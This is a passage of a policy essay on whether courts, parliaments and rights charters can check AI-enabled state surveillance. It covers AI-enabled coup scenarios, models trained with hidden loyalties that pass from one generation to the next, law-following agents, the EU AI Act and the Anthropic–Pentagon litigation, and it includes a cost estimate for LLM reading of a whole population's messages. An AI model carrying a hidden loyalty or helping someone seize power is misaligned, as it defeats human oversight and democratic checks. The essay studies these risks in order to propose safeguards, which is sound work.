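Comparing states or provinces within one country would help show whether rights charters affect surveillance. Queensland's charter took full effect in January 2020, while neighbouring New South Wales still has none. Both are subject to the same federal constitution, and their police can buy from the same suppliers, so researchers could compare how the two forces' use of face matching or number-plate data changed after 2020. Victoria and the Australian Capital Territory, which adopted charters earlier, would provide further comparisons. This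 would test a charter against parliamentary protection, but not against courts that can annul statutes.

Missing data would remain a problem because constitutional structures affect what officials publish. British courts require police to publish their rules on face matching, and an American prosecution can force the disclosure of a surveillance tool. A police force that never has to explain itself to a judge or a committee would leave blank rows in the dataset, and a researcher who dropped those rows would make the weakest system look better than it is.

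## How advanced AI could weaken courts and parliaments as checks

A court order to disconnect a database or recall a patrol takes effect only if officials obey it. A parliament depends on the same officials when it repeals a surveillance power. Chinese police departments that bought facial recognition later hired fewer officers. If software takes over much more police work, whoever controls it may be able to ignore judges and legislators.

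### The argument from human refusal

On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Staff and members barricaded the doors and pushed the soldiers back, and the soldiers did not fire. *The Authoritarian Risks of AI Surveillance* (Tokson, 2025) recounts that a party spokeswoman grabbed a soldier's rifle and asked whether he was ashamed, and he backed down. Less than three hours after the declaration, 190 members voted to lift martial law, and four months later the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office.

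The formal checks worked only because the soldiers' hesitation gave members time to vote. Tokson argues that automated forces would not hesitate, and that a commander with them would need to persuade far fewer people. At the extreme, one person could dominate an area without any human supporters.

Automation also removes witnesses. A programme that runs with a dozen administrators has fewer potential Edward Snowdens than one with thousands of analysts.

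Refusal is a weak check on everyday surveillance, though, because officials usually comply. Polish agents hacked the phone of an opposition campaign manager with judges' approval. Melanie Krause, the acting head of the IRS, decided to resign in April 2025 after the agency agreed to share taxpayers' addresses with immigration officers, but the agreement went ahead. People seem more likely to refuse when an order means violence against their own neighbours. On 9 October 1989 East German security forces stood by while about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, and the Berlin Wall opened a month later. So refusal probably matters most once a government has already evaded its courts.

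### The Stasi and a language model

East Germany had one of the most labour-intensive surveillance systems in history. By 1988 its secret police, the Stasi, had 91,015 full-time employees and 189,000 informers, according to the BStU, the agency that looked after the Stasi's files. The country had 16 million people, according to DW's *Citizen Spies* (2008), so there was one full-time employee for every 176 residents, and one employee or informer for every 57. A country of ten million would need about 57,000 employees and 118,000 informers to match it.

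If a government today could obtain every message that ten million people send and had a small language model read them, the estimated cost would depend on a few assumptions.

| Item | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Messages | 50 per person per day, about the WhatsApp average in 2020 |
| Length | 20 tokens each (tokens are the word fragments that models process), or about 15 words |
| Context | 1,000 tokens per person per day for instructions and earlier notes |
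| Output | A note and risk score of 100 tokens per person per day |
| Price | $0.10 per million tokens read and $0.40 per million written, Google's list price for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in mid-2025 |

The model would read 20 billion tokens a day for $2,000 and write one billion for $400, which comes to about $876,000 a year, or less than nine cents per resident. Prices vary between models and have changed since 2025, but even a model 100 times as expensive would cost less than nine dollars per resident a year. At five seconds a message, the same reading would take about 87,000 people working eight hours every day. Paying each of them $50,000 a year would cost more than $4 billion annually.

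The calculation covers only reading, but the Stasi's staff also spied abroad, guarded buildings and interrogated prisoners, and its informers reported conversations that nobody had written down. The calculation also leaves out collecting the messages, which could be the hard part. Many messaging services encrypt messages so that the company cannot read them, so a state would need access to the phones themselves, as Polish agents had through Pegasus and Australian police had through AN0M.

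Officers would also have to follow up the results. If the model flagged one person in 1,000 each day and each officer could check 20 flags a day, the state would need 500 officers. They would cost $25 million a year, almost 30 times as much as the model, and many of the people they investigated would have made a joke that the software misread. But 500 is less than 1% of the full-time staff the state would need at the Stasi's ratio. A government that wanted to watch everyone would have to recruit and trust hundreds of people instead of tens of thousands.

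### Loyal systems, hidden loyalties and exclusive access

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes how such a shift could end in a coup. Forethought is a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. The paper considers AI systems that outperform the best human experts in fields such as weapons design, strategy and hacking, and robots that can fully replace soldiers. It cites a count of more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010. Mature democracies have largely avoided coups because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. Advanced AI could remove that protection in three ways.

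One risk to these checks is an AI workforce that is openly loyal to a leader, meaning that its developers have trained it to put that person's orders first. This could happen without a plot. In one of Forethought's scenarios, an army under pressure from a rival buys robots trained to obey both the law and the head of state, and nobody specifies which prevails when they conflict. Training them to obey the head of state sounds reasonable because a head of state has a legitimate claim to command the army. A few loyal units might be enough for a coup, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces did not intervene.

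Replacing human officers with an automated force changes how effective a court order is. If judges rule a command illegal and the president insists it is lawful, a human officer has to choose which to obey. With an automated force, developers and procurement officials made that choice earlier, possibly without noticing, when they decided how the system should treat conflicting authorities.

AI systems could also be secretly loyal to one person. A chief executive could replace researchers with obedient AI systems and tell them to give the next generation a hidden loyalty to him. Each generation could pass this loyalty on to its successor, until an army buys systems that contain it. Researchers have already trained models that hide a goal until a trigger appears. In 2025 Forethought judged that it would still be very difficult to put such a loyalty into a prominent model unnoticed, but expected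 this to become easier once AI does most AI research.

Constitutional courts are poorly placed to deal with an AI system's hidden loyalty. Constitutional and charter rights mostly bind the state, so a citizen could not ask Germany's constitutional court or a British judge to review a company executive's instructions to researchers. Parliaments can regulate companies and prosecutors can charge conspirators, but both would first have to discover the hidden loyalty.

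The remaining danger is that executives or senior officials could keep the best AI systems to themselves. Few companies can afford to build leading models, and they use new ones internally before releasing them. People with exclusive access could use these systems to hack opponents, plan campaigns and look for weaknesses in constitutional safeguards. Fidesz needed skilled lawyers and time to remake Hungary's Constitutional Court. A leader with a much better legal model than the opposition, the press or the judges had might do the same quickly and with few lawyers.

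No army has replaced its soldiers with robots, so the military scenarios remain some way off, but much of the damage Forethought describes doesn't require robots. Governments often lack the staff to use their legal powers fully. Cheap AI labour would let them do so, including against selected opponents.

### A president without staffing limits

*The Unitary Artificial Executive*, a lecture by University of Minnesota law professor Rozenshtein (2025), argues that AI could concentrate power in the White House with tools that exist now or will within a few years, and that most of this would fit current constitutional doctrine. The title refers to unitary executive theory, under which the president must control all decisions of the executive branch.

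Four of his mechanisms expand presidential power. American judges tend to defer to the president in emergencies, and emergency powers have been limited because emergencies end. Constant AI-assisted attacks on power grids or banks could create a permanent emergency, and the United States already has more than 40 continuing national emergencies.

AI could also weaken these checks by changing how laws are enforced. Legislators set harsh penalties on the assumption that officials would overlook most minor breaches. Software could find every visa overstay and issue a deportation order for each, which would make the law far harsher than Congress intended. Courts might find little to object to, since the system would treat everyone alike. This scenario probably understates how hard it is to carry out the orders, because deportation still takes officers, detention places and hearings. Full enforcement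 is more plausible for fines, benefits and permits, where a computer can carry out the decision.

Rozenshtein also expects a president to flood public debate with personalised messages, because American courts do not limit how much the government itself may say. Voters who never hear about a ruling or a congressional hearing cannot punish a president for ignoring it. Rozenshtein uses the legal scholar Ashley Deeks's phrase "double black box" for national security AI, because nobody can fully explain how the AI reached its decision and official secrecy hides the system from outsiders. In his example, a military system detects an intrusion and finishes a counterattack within minutes, and congressional leaders learn about it from television.

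The last mechanism is tighter presidential control over the executive branch. A president nominally directs nearly three million employees but cannot know what they are doing, and officials who dislike an order can delay it or interpret it loosely. Rozenshtein imagines a model trained on the president's speeches and orders that checks every memo in every agency for agreement with the president, even on subjects the president has never considered. In early 2025 DOGE used Llama 2, a Meta model, to classify replies to an email offering federal employees the chance to resign. That use was far more limited, but it shows that the legal obstacles are low, since federal employees have little privacy in their work messages.

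Rozenshtein concludes that the friction inside a bureaucracy, which supporters of the theory regard as a defect, helps prevent tyranny. That friction can also obstruct an elected government's lawful programme, and he wants AI in government because it could make services faster and less biased.

### How each check could fail

A court that annuls a statute removes the power for everyone, but often years after the police began to use it. AI would make that delay more harmful, because a government could build profiles of far more people in the meantime. A ministry with a good legal model could also have a new bill ready on the day of the judgment, and each version would need a fresh complaint. Violations would also be harder to notice. More than 2,000 people had access to Hesse's platform and could notice if the police ignored the conditions that the court set in 2023. If a system runs itself,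 perhaps only its administrators would know about a violation.

**Warrants.** A warrant requirement protects particular kinds of information, but an AI model may be able to infer the same facts from unprotected information. Police who need a warrant for a phone's location might still discover its owner's visit to a clinic by combining number-plate records, purchased data and public posts. Tokson suggests that citywide sensors could also let police avoid warrants by producing probable cause against almost any resident for something like speeding or jaywalking. Since 2001 the US Supreme Court has allowed arrests for offences as minor as not wearing a seat belt, and officers who arrest someone may search that person and often the car. Police could then choose search targets for political reasons without asking a magistrate.

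In rights charter cases, British judges have looked mainly at how far published rules confine officers' discretion, so automation could make surveillance easier to defend even as it becomes more extensive. The proportionality test should prevent this, but the judges in *Bridges* did not add up small intrusions. A government could therefore argue that a model that scans ten million messages and discards nearly all of them commits only ten million negligible intrusions. Judges would probably treat private messages as more sensitive than faces in a street, but they would still have to rely on written reasons for each use. A model can produce plausible reasons in seconds, whether or not a senior officer has thought about the case.

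A parliamentary committee needs time, a text to examine and witnesses who know what is happening. Australia's intelligence committee had too little time to examine the encryption law, and the AN0M police operation stayed secret until the arrests. AI could also leave committees without a text, because a supplier can add surveillance capabilities through a software update, which needs no bill. A ministry could answer a committee's questions with tens of thousands of AI-generated pages, which a small staff could hardly check without similar tools.

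**Prior authorisation.** Few judges are available to approve surveillance in advance. The 11 judges of the American surveillance court approve yearly procedures for section 702 surveillance rather than each of its roughly 350,000 targets. If they had to approve every target, each judge would face about 127 per working day, with less than four minutes for each. Software that finds suspects in bulk would put domestic police and magistrates in the same position. Legislators would then be under pressure to replace individual warrants with approval of whole programmes, or magistrates would have to sign warrants faster than they could read them.

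### Years to a judgment, months to a doubling

These weaknesses grow the longer a case takes. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures their ability mostly on software tasks. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. On METR's newer and harder tasks, public models now reach up to 27 hours. The last column below applies the 3.6-month doubling time to each delay, although progress was slower during most of those years.

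| Case | First use or first law | Binding judgment | Delay in months | Doublings at 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hesse: police data analysis | Statute, June 2018 | February 2023 | 56 | About 16 |
| *Bridges*: live facial recognition | Cameras in Cardiff, December 2017 | August 2020 | 32 | About 9 |
| *Tamiefuna*: police photograph | Traffic stop, 2019 | April 2025 | At least 63 | At least 17 |
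| *Chatrie*: geofence warrant | Robbery inquiry, from May 2019 | June 2026 | 85 | About 24 |

Even the shortest delay would allow about nine doublings, a roughly 470-fold increase. Models would go from handling tasks that take a person 27 hours to tasks that take about six working years. If anything close to this happened, a court could easily end up ruling on a tool that police had already replaced.

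The pace of growth in AI time horizons is fairly well established. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves are less certain, because a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would change them by more than a factor of two in either direction.

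Doublings in AI time horizons are harder to interpret. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Equal numbers of doublings therefore do not represent equal progress. The tasks are also self-contained and precisely specified, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, whereas most real work depends on earlier conversations and unwritten knowledge.

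Models do worse on work that calls for judgment. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that when METR asked models to design AI evaluations for its own research, its staff found none good enough to use, though the best recent attempt came close. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts with data on actual work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, projections from METR's chart were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. Naam derived those projections from a separate index of AI ability, so part of the gap may come from the conversion.

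The comparison has a more basic limit when applied to surveillance. Reading a message takes a person a few seconds, and models could do that long before they could handle a 27-hour task. The ability to handle longer tasks matters more for software that could run an entire investigation, from the first tip to the arrest request. Police forces also adopt new tools slowly. In 2022 Hesse was still using the platform it had bought in 2017, so the 2023 ruling applied to a tool that was still in use.

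The table also contains only slow cases, but courts can move quickly when someone knows about the surveillance and has a right to sue. Australia's High Court struck down the ankle monitor rule about a year after Parliament created the visa conditions, and an American judge blocked the IRS's address-sharing procedure in the year it began.

### Why the checks might hold

Courts may be most useful as a check early on, before anyone has to refuse an order. Forethought notes that coups have become less common in recent decades, while concern has grown about backsliding, in which a leader removes checks from within the political system. Backsliding usually requires legislation, as it did in Hungary, and courts can review legislation. Tokson therefore wants American courts to assume that AI policing will become pervasive and that officials will use it aggressively, and to set limits before one automated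 system has a monopoly on force in a city.

This reply depends on independent judges and on law that lets them object. If Rozenshtein is right that his mechanisms fit American doctrine, even an honest, independent American judge might allow most of them. German judges have a better chance of acting early because they assess a power by what its wording permits.

Checks can help even if a determined president could eventually defeat them. Forethought argues that many leaders would seize power only if an easy opportunity arose. A procurement rule or a committee inquiry might prevent that opportunity.

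A more practical reply is that people remain involved. Police officers, for example, still make the arrests that London's cameras lead to. But according to Rozenshtein's figures for Project Maven, an American military program for analysing video, twenty people using AI now do work that once took 2,000, so some people could still object, but far fewer than before.

Suppliers can refuse as well. In the *Chatrie* investigation, Google made the police shorten their list of phones before it released more data. Forethought points out that a government cannot change a supplier's terms of service on its own, so a contract that forbids certain uses can outlast the minister who signed it. But Meta could not have stopped DOGE from using Llama 2, because anyone can download the model. The surveillance of ten million people described above needs only a small, cheap model, and many such models can be downloaded.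 Companies can therefore restrain uses that require the strongest systems, such as hacking or legal strategy, much more effectively than the reading of messages.

Overseers can also use AI to read records cheaply. Australian agencies authorised roughly 300,000 disclosures of retained data a year in the scheme's early years, far more than any inspector could examine. If each file ran to 5,000 tokens, the small model in the example could read all of them for about $150. An inspector could then check every authorisation against the evidence behind it instead of taking a sample, and a defence lawyer could search a million disclosed messages for any that help the client. Forethought wants auditors to have the most capable systems for AI research, since an auditor with weaker tools might miss a hidden loyalty.

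Overseers have usually been held back more by lack of access than by cost. An AI model used for oversight can read only the files that an agency hands over, and India's government did not cooperate even with the experts whom the Supreme Court appointed to investigate Pegasus.

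## Proposed and enacted rules for state use of AI

Several rules apply before police or soldiers start using an AI system, so they depend less on what agencies later let overseers see. The most detailed one in force is the EU's AI Act, a 2024 regulation that applies directly in all 27 member states.

### The EU AI Act

Article 5 of the Act, which took effect in February 2025, prohibits some uses of AI. Police may not use live facial recognition in public places except to look for missing people or victims of crimes such as abduction, to respond to a specific and imminent threat to life or a real threat of terrorism, or to search for suspects in serious crimes. The last exception covers 16 kinds of crime, such as murder and armed robbery, and applies only if the offence can carry at least four years in prison.

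The exceptions apply only in member states that have passed a statute adopting them. Germany appears to have done so in its new law on the Federal Police. Each use also needs approval from a judge or independent authority. In an emergency, police may start before applying, but they must apply within 24 hours, and must stop and delete the data if approval is refused. London's police, who are no longer bound by EU law, could not run their present operations under these rules because their watchlists include people suspected of theft.

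Another clause bans software that predicts, solely from profiling or personality traits, whether someone will commit a crime. Police may still use software to support a human assessment based on verifiable facts linked to a crime. The clause covers predictions about people, so it does not apply to systems that score places, such as London's hexagons.

The EU AI Act protects a protester most strongly against live facial recognition. Police could not scan a march for its organisers in real time, because organising a march is not one of the crimes the Act lists. But they could film the march and match her face the next day. The Act classes such later searches as high-risk, so police may run them if they meet certain duties. They need approval within 48 hours at the latest, except for a first search to identify a suspect from facts linked to an offence. The Act also bans using software to infer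 her political opinions from her face, but Article 5 does not ban inferring them from her phone's movements.

The duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but six days earlier an amendment, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to December 2027 for uses such as policing and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). The European Commission had argued that the necessary technical standards were not ready. The postponed duties include logging each face search and normally having two people confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

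The Act also excludes AI that a state uses exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. An intelligence service may therefore run software that Article 5 bans the police from using. If police use the same system against ordinary crime, the Act covers that use, but outsiders may be unable to discover it is happening.

No national parliament can repeal the EU AI Act. An amendment needs a proposal from the Commission, a majority in the European Parliament and a weighted majority of governments. This barrier is modest, since the Omnibus took only about eight months. A national majority can more easily adopt every exception by ordinary statute and exempt its own police from fines, because the Act leaves that choice to each state. Hungary's parliament expanded the use of face matching against banned marches six weeks after Article 5 took effect. Penalties under the Act became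 available only in August 2025, five weeks after Budapest Pride.

### Agents that refuse unlawful orders

In *Law-Following AI* (2025), O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan, Tay and Winter argue that developers should design AI agents, systems that carry out computer tasks on their own, to refuse orders that break core parts of constitutional and criminal law, at least in high-stakes settings such as government. Older schemes tried to translate statutes into code, whereas this one relies on current models' ability to read and apply laws written in ordinary language.

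The proposal mainly concerns the action stage, where automation would otherwise remove the soldier or clerk who might refuse. Its main difficulty is that someone has to decide what is lawful. If agents follow the government's lawyers, they offer little protection. In 2002 the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions bind the executive branch, defined torture so narrowly that many brutal interrogation methods did not qualify. The department withdrew the opinion only in 2004. If the developer decides, a private company is interpreting the constitution. If each agent decides for itself, every copy may make the same mistake at once.

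In June 2025, a Hungarian statute allowed the authorities to ban the Budapest Pride march and use face matching on participants, and the country's highest ordinary court had upheld such a ban. The EU's Court of Justice did not rule against the underlying law until ten months later. An AI agent asked to identify the marchers would have done so if it deferred to domestic courts. To refuse, it would have had to conclude on its own that EU law overrode the statute.

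Narrow duties avoid some of this. Developers could train agents to treat a binding court order as conclusive and never to stop an elected parliament from meeting. The second rule would have been enough on the night of martial law in South Korea. The constitution there obliges the president to lift martial law if a majority of the National Assembly demands it, so an agent would only have had to let the Assembly meet, without judging whether the emergency was real.

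Refusals also depend on the model staying as its developer trained it, and a government that holds the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) can retrain it to comply. An agent that obeys the law would not prevent surveillance that the law allows. American police generally need no warrant to link records they lawfully hold, so a law-following agent would link them continuously.

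### Dividing control

Forethought proposes a wider set of safeguards against coups. Developers would publish rules against helping anyone seize power and write them into government contracts. Outsiders would audit models, along with their training data and code, for hidden loyalties. Security measures would have to hold even against a company's own senior executives. Several independent parties would have access to the most capable systems, so that a court or opposition party could examine a bill with tools as good as the ministry's. Armed forces would buy AI from more than one supplier, and no single person could direct enough military AI to stage a coup.

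The number of suppliers matters less than how their systems respond to one another. If an army buys its robots in equal shares from three companies and one company's robots have a hidden loyalty, a third of the force is compromised. Past coups have succeeded with a far smaller share. The other two-thirds help only if their commanders or their own instructions make them intervene. Sharing the most capable models also gives more people the chance to steal or misuse them.

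Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards, but argues that leaders who do not know who will hold power next have good reason to accept limits on everyone. That argument is most persuasive before an election with an uncertain result.

### A statute first, an expiry date and a log

A simpler rule would forbid agencies to use a new surveillance system until the legislature has passed a statute authorizing it. Some American local governments have a version of this rule, which requires departments to get elected members' approval for surveillance technology. Santa Clara County in California adopted one in 2016, and Seattle, Oakland and San Francisco followed. The rule can cover all four stages, but officials may claim that a software update is not a new system. The statute would therefore have to list permitted functions, so that any other function needs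 another vote. German legislators already have a reason to write such lists, because their Constitutional Court assesses a power by everything its wording permits.

The rule guarantees a vote, but the resulting law may provide only a legal basis. New Zealand's 2026 act on police photography provided little more.

Expiry dates force legislators to vote again once they know how a power has worked. Congress attached one to 16 surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001, then made 14 of them permanent in 2006. Parliament passed Britain's Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act eight days after the Birmingham pub bombings of 1974, and successive versions lasted until a permanent law replaced them a quarter of a century later. Surveillance can also continue past an expiry date, as it may under section 702 for nine months after the law lapsed. For AI, an expiry clause would need to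 cover the profiles software has produced and any models agencies have trained on the data, which would otherwise remain after the power expired.

A tamper-proof log would help judges and committees at the linking and inference stages, which leave no visible trace. Whenever an officer ran a search, the system would record the officer, the purpose and the files opened. It would then compute a hash, a short code that depends on the new entry and on the previous hash:

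hash *n* = H(entry *n*, hash *n* − 1)

If someone altered an old entry, every later hash would change. The agency would send the latest hash each day to a court and to opposition members of a committee, so it could not later rewrite its records unnoticed. Since a hash reveals nothing useful about the searches, even a secret service could send one. If a dispute arose, a judge could demand the entries behind the hash. If Hesse's police logged one entry for each of their 14,000 yearly cases, they would add about 38 a day, few enough for a small staff to read.

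The log would make it much harder to destroy evidence afterwards, but it would not record searches run on a copy of the database elsewhere, and officers could still enter a false purpose.

### Anthropic and the Department of War

No US statute specifically bans the use of AI for mass surveillance of Americans. In 2026 Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, tried to keep such a limit in its contracts with US defence agencies. The agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic allowed its use for foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but not for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, demanded a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District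 of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the limits. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth forbade military contractors to do any business with it. Its main rival, OpenAI, made a deal with the Pentagon within hours, according to ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026).

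The government's main argument concerned Anthropic's control over its model. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with the company, feared that it could change the model's behaviour and disrupt a military operation. He said its leaders had suggested that officials would have to call for permission for each exception. He also cited an executive who had questioned Claude's use in an operation abroad, although Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told the department that the company did not object to that use. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes the Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell as saying that the department "has no interest in using AI to conduct mass surveillance of Americans", which he called illegal. Thayer (2026) argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a military faces serious uncertainty if a critical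 supplier reserves control over lawful uses.

Amodei replied that existing law was not written for what AI can do with data on Americans, and that Claude might collect more than its user intended. He offered to help the department switch to another supplier. ACLU and CDT (2026) supported Anthropic with a brief describing how much data the department and other agencies collect and the dangers of applying AI to it.

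The main issue is what counts as "lawful". Anthropic's clause would have restricted the department only because mass surveillance is not plainly illegal. American agencies can buy location records, combine many databases and rank people with few constitutional limits. A contract that permits every lawful use therefore largely leaves the executive's own lawyers to decide which uses are allowed. The same problem arises with law-following agents.

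### Two courts, two statutes

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, and the courts reached opposite results. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco set aside the designation under the first, which concerns sabotage or subversion by an "adversary". She found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and denied it a prior hearing. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to agreeing contract language. Lin also blocked the president's ban and the order to contractors, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). But she stressed that the department could choose any supplier it liked.

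On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes both opinions at length. The second law covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product, and Judge Gregory Katsas held that this requires no bad motive. Anthropic cannot reach a model it has already delivered, but it shapes each new version through training, and the department will need new versions. Katsas also found that Anthropic lost the business for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions.

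Judge Karen Henderson dissented, reading "manipulate" as covering only deceptive and subversive acts because the words around it include "sabotage". She warned that under the majority's reading, the next supplier would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) similarly faults the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's words pointed to different threats.

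The majority's reading could also affect law-following AI. Training a model to refuse unlawful orders changes the product in a way that may frustrate the buyer. If motive is irrelevant, a future secretary could try to treat that refusal as a supply chain risk.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The court had apparently not decided by early December, so the second designation stands.

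### Should a company's refusal count as a safeguard?

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military decisions, and said that unelected technology executives should not determine the future of the armed forces. The objection has merit whatever one thinks of his methods. The public cannot vote out a company's executives, who may refuse something the public wants or drop a principle when it becomes expensive. A supplier able to switch off an army's systems would also hold a dangerous amount of power.

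A company's refusal is also weak protection for the people under surveillance. Lin found that Anthropic's limit was purely contractual, because the company could not enforce it technically or see how the department used Claude. Other suppliers can also take the work. In 2006 USA Today reported that the phone company Qwest had refused to give the NSA its customers' call records without a court order, but larger companies had handed theirs over, so Qwest's refusal protected only its own customers.

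A company's refusal does have advantages that courts lack. It can come before the first use, and the company does not have to prove that anyone has been watched. The public can also learn from it what the government is asking for. The Pentagon demanded its clause in autumn 2025, and by January journalists were reporting both sides' positions, although no lawsuit had begun. A free society can protect a company's freedom to decline a sale without letting it control the product after a sale, and Anthropic's offer to help the department leave suggests that the two can be separated.

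Congress has considered some protection for suppliers. In July, a defence bill contained language that would stop the department from designating a domestic company for declining contract terms, according to *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026). In October, a bipartisan Senate bill proposed reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors, according to Vincent's *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (2026). Neither proposal, as described, would ban the surveillance. On the outcome scale, the dispute has so far left the power unchanged.

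### Which rules to entrench

An ordinary majority could weaken all of these rules, though in different ways. Entrenchment would block some of those ways and make others worse.

| Rule | Stage it reaches | How a simple majority could undo it | Effect of entrenching it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on live facial recognition | Collection to action | Adopt every exception; outside the EU, repeal the limits | Would fix a list of crimes and a definition of "live" that may age badly |
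| Agents that refuse unlawful orders | Mainly action | Legalise the act, or stop requiring such agents | Useful for a few duties, such as obeying court orders |
| Shared access, audits, several suppliers and divided command | Inference and action | Change procurement or military law | Useful for command; would freeze details of procurement |
| A statute before first use | All four | Pass one very broad statute | Useful if courts can reject vague wording |
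| Expiry dates | All four | Renew the power each time | Useful as a maximum term |
| Logs open to courts and opposition members | Linking and inference | End access or stop funding the system | Useful, because the governing majority has most to hide |
| A supplier's freedom to refuse | All four | Compel supply by statute | Could protect a company that obstructs a legitimate policy |

The argument for entrenchment is that a government that controls a surveillance system benefits from looser rules and also controls the votes to loosen them, while the people it watches may be few or unpopular. The main argument against it is that legislators in 2026 cannot know what police software will do in 2040, and a mistaken rule would be as hard to remove as a good one. A constitutional ban on police AI, for example, might also keep inspectors from using AI to read the police's own logs. A rule that a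 person must approve every decision could survive long after people had begun approving decisions without thinking.

Germany's constitution already contains some detailed surveillance rules. In 1998 parliament amended Article 13 of the Basic Law to let police bug homes when investigating particularly serious crimes. The amendment normally requires approval by three judges, a time limit and a yearly report to the Bundestag. Leutheusser-Schnarrenberger, who had resigned as justice minister over the plan, complained to the Constitutional Court along with others. In 2004 the court upheld the amendment but found much of the implementing law unconstitutional. Police have rarely used the power since. Most of the rules added to the constitution are procedural, so newer microphones have not made them obsolete.

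In November 2022, New Zealand's Parliament voted to require a 60% majority for any future privatisation of water services. It removed the clause within weeks, after constitutional lawyers objected that a temporary majority was binding later ones on an ordinary political question. New Zealand does require a 75% vote in Parliament or a referendum to change some election rules. A simple majority could repeal the section that imposes this requirement, but none has done so. A similar clause for surveillance logs would give a country with a statutory charter some protection, as long as politicians feared the political consequences of repealing it.

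Writing new protections into the constitution is very difficult in some countries. The United States last added a constitutional amendment in 1992, and Australian voters have approved only eight of 45 proposed amendments. It is more realistic in Germany, where Article 44 of the Basic Law already lets a quarter of the Bundestag's members force it to set up a committee of inquiry. If the Basic Law also gave that quarter the right to inspect surveillance logs, a governing majority could not remove the right without two-thirds majorities in both chambers.
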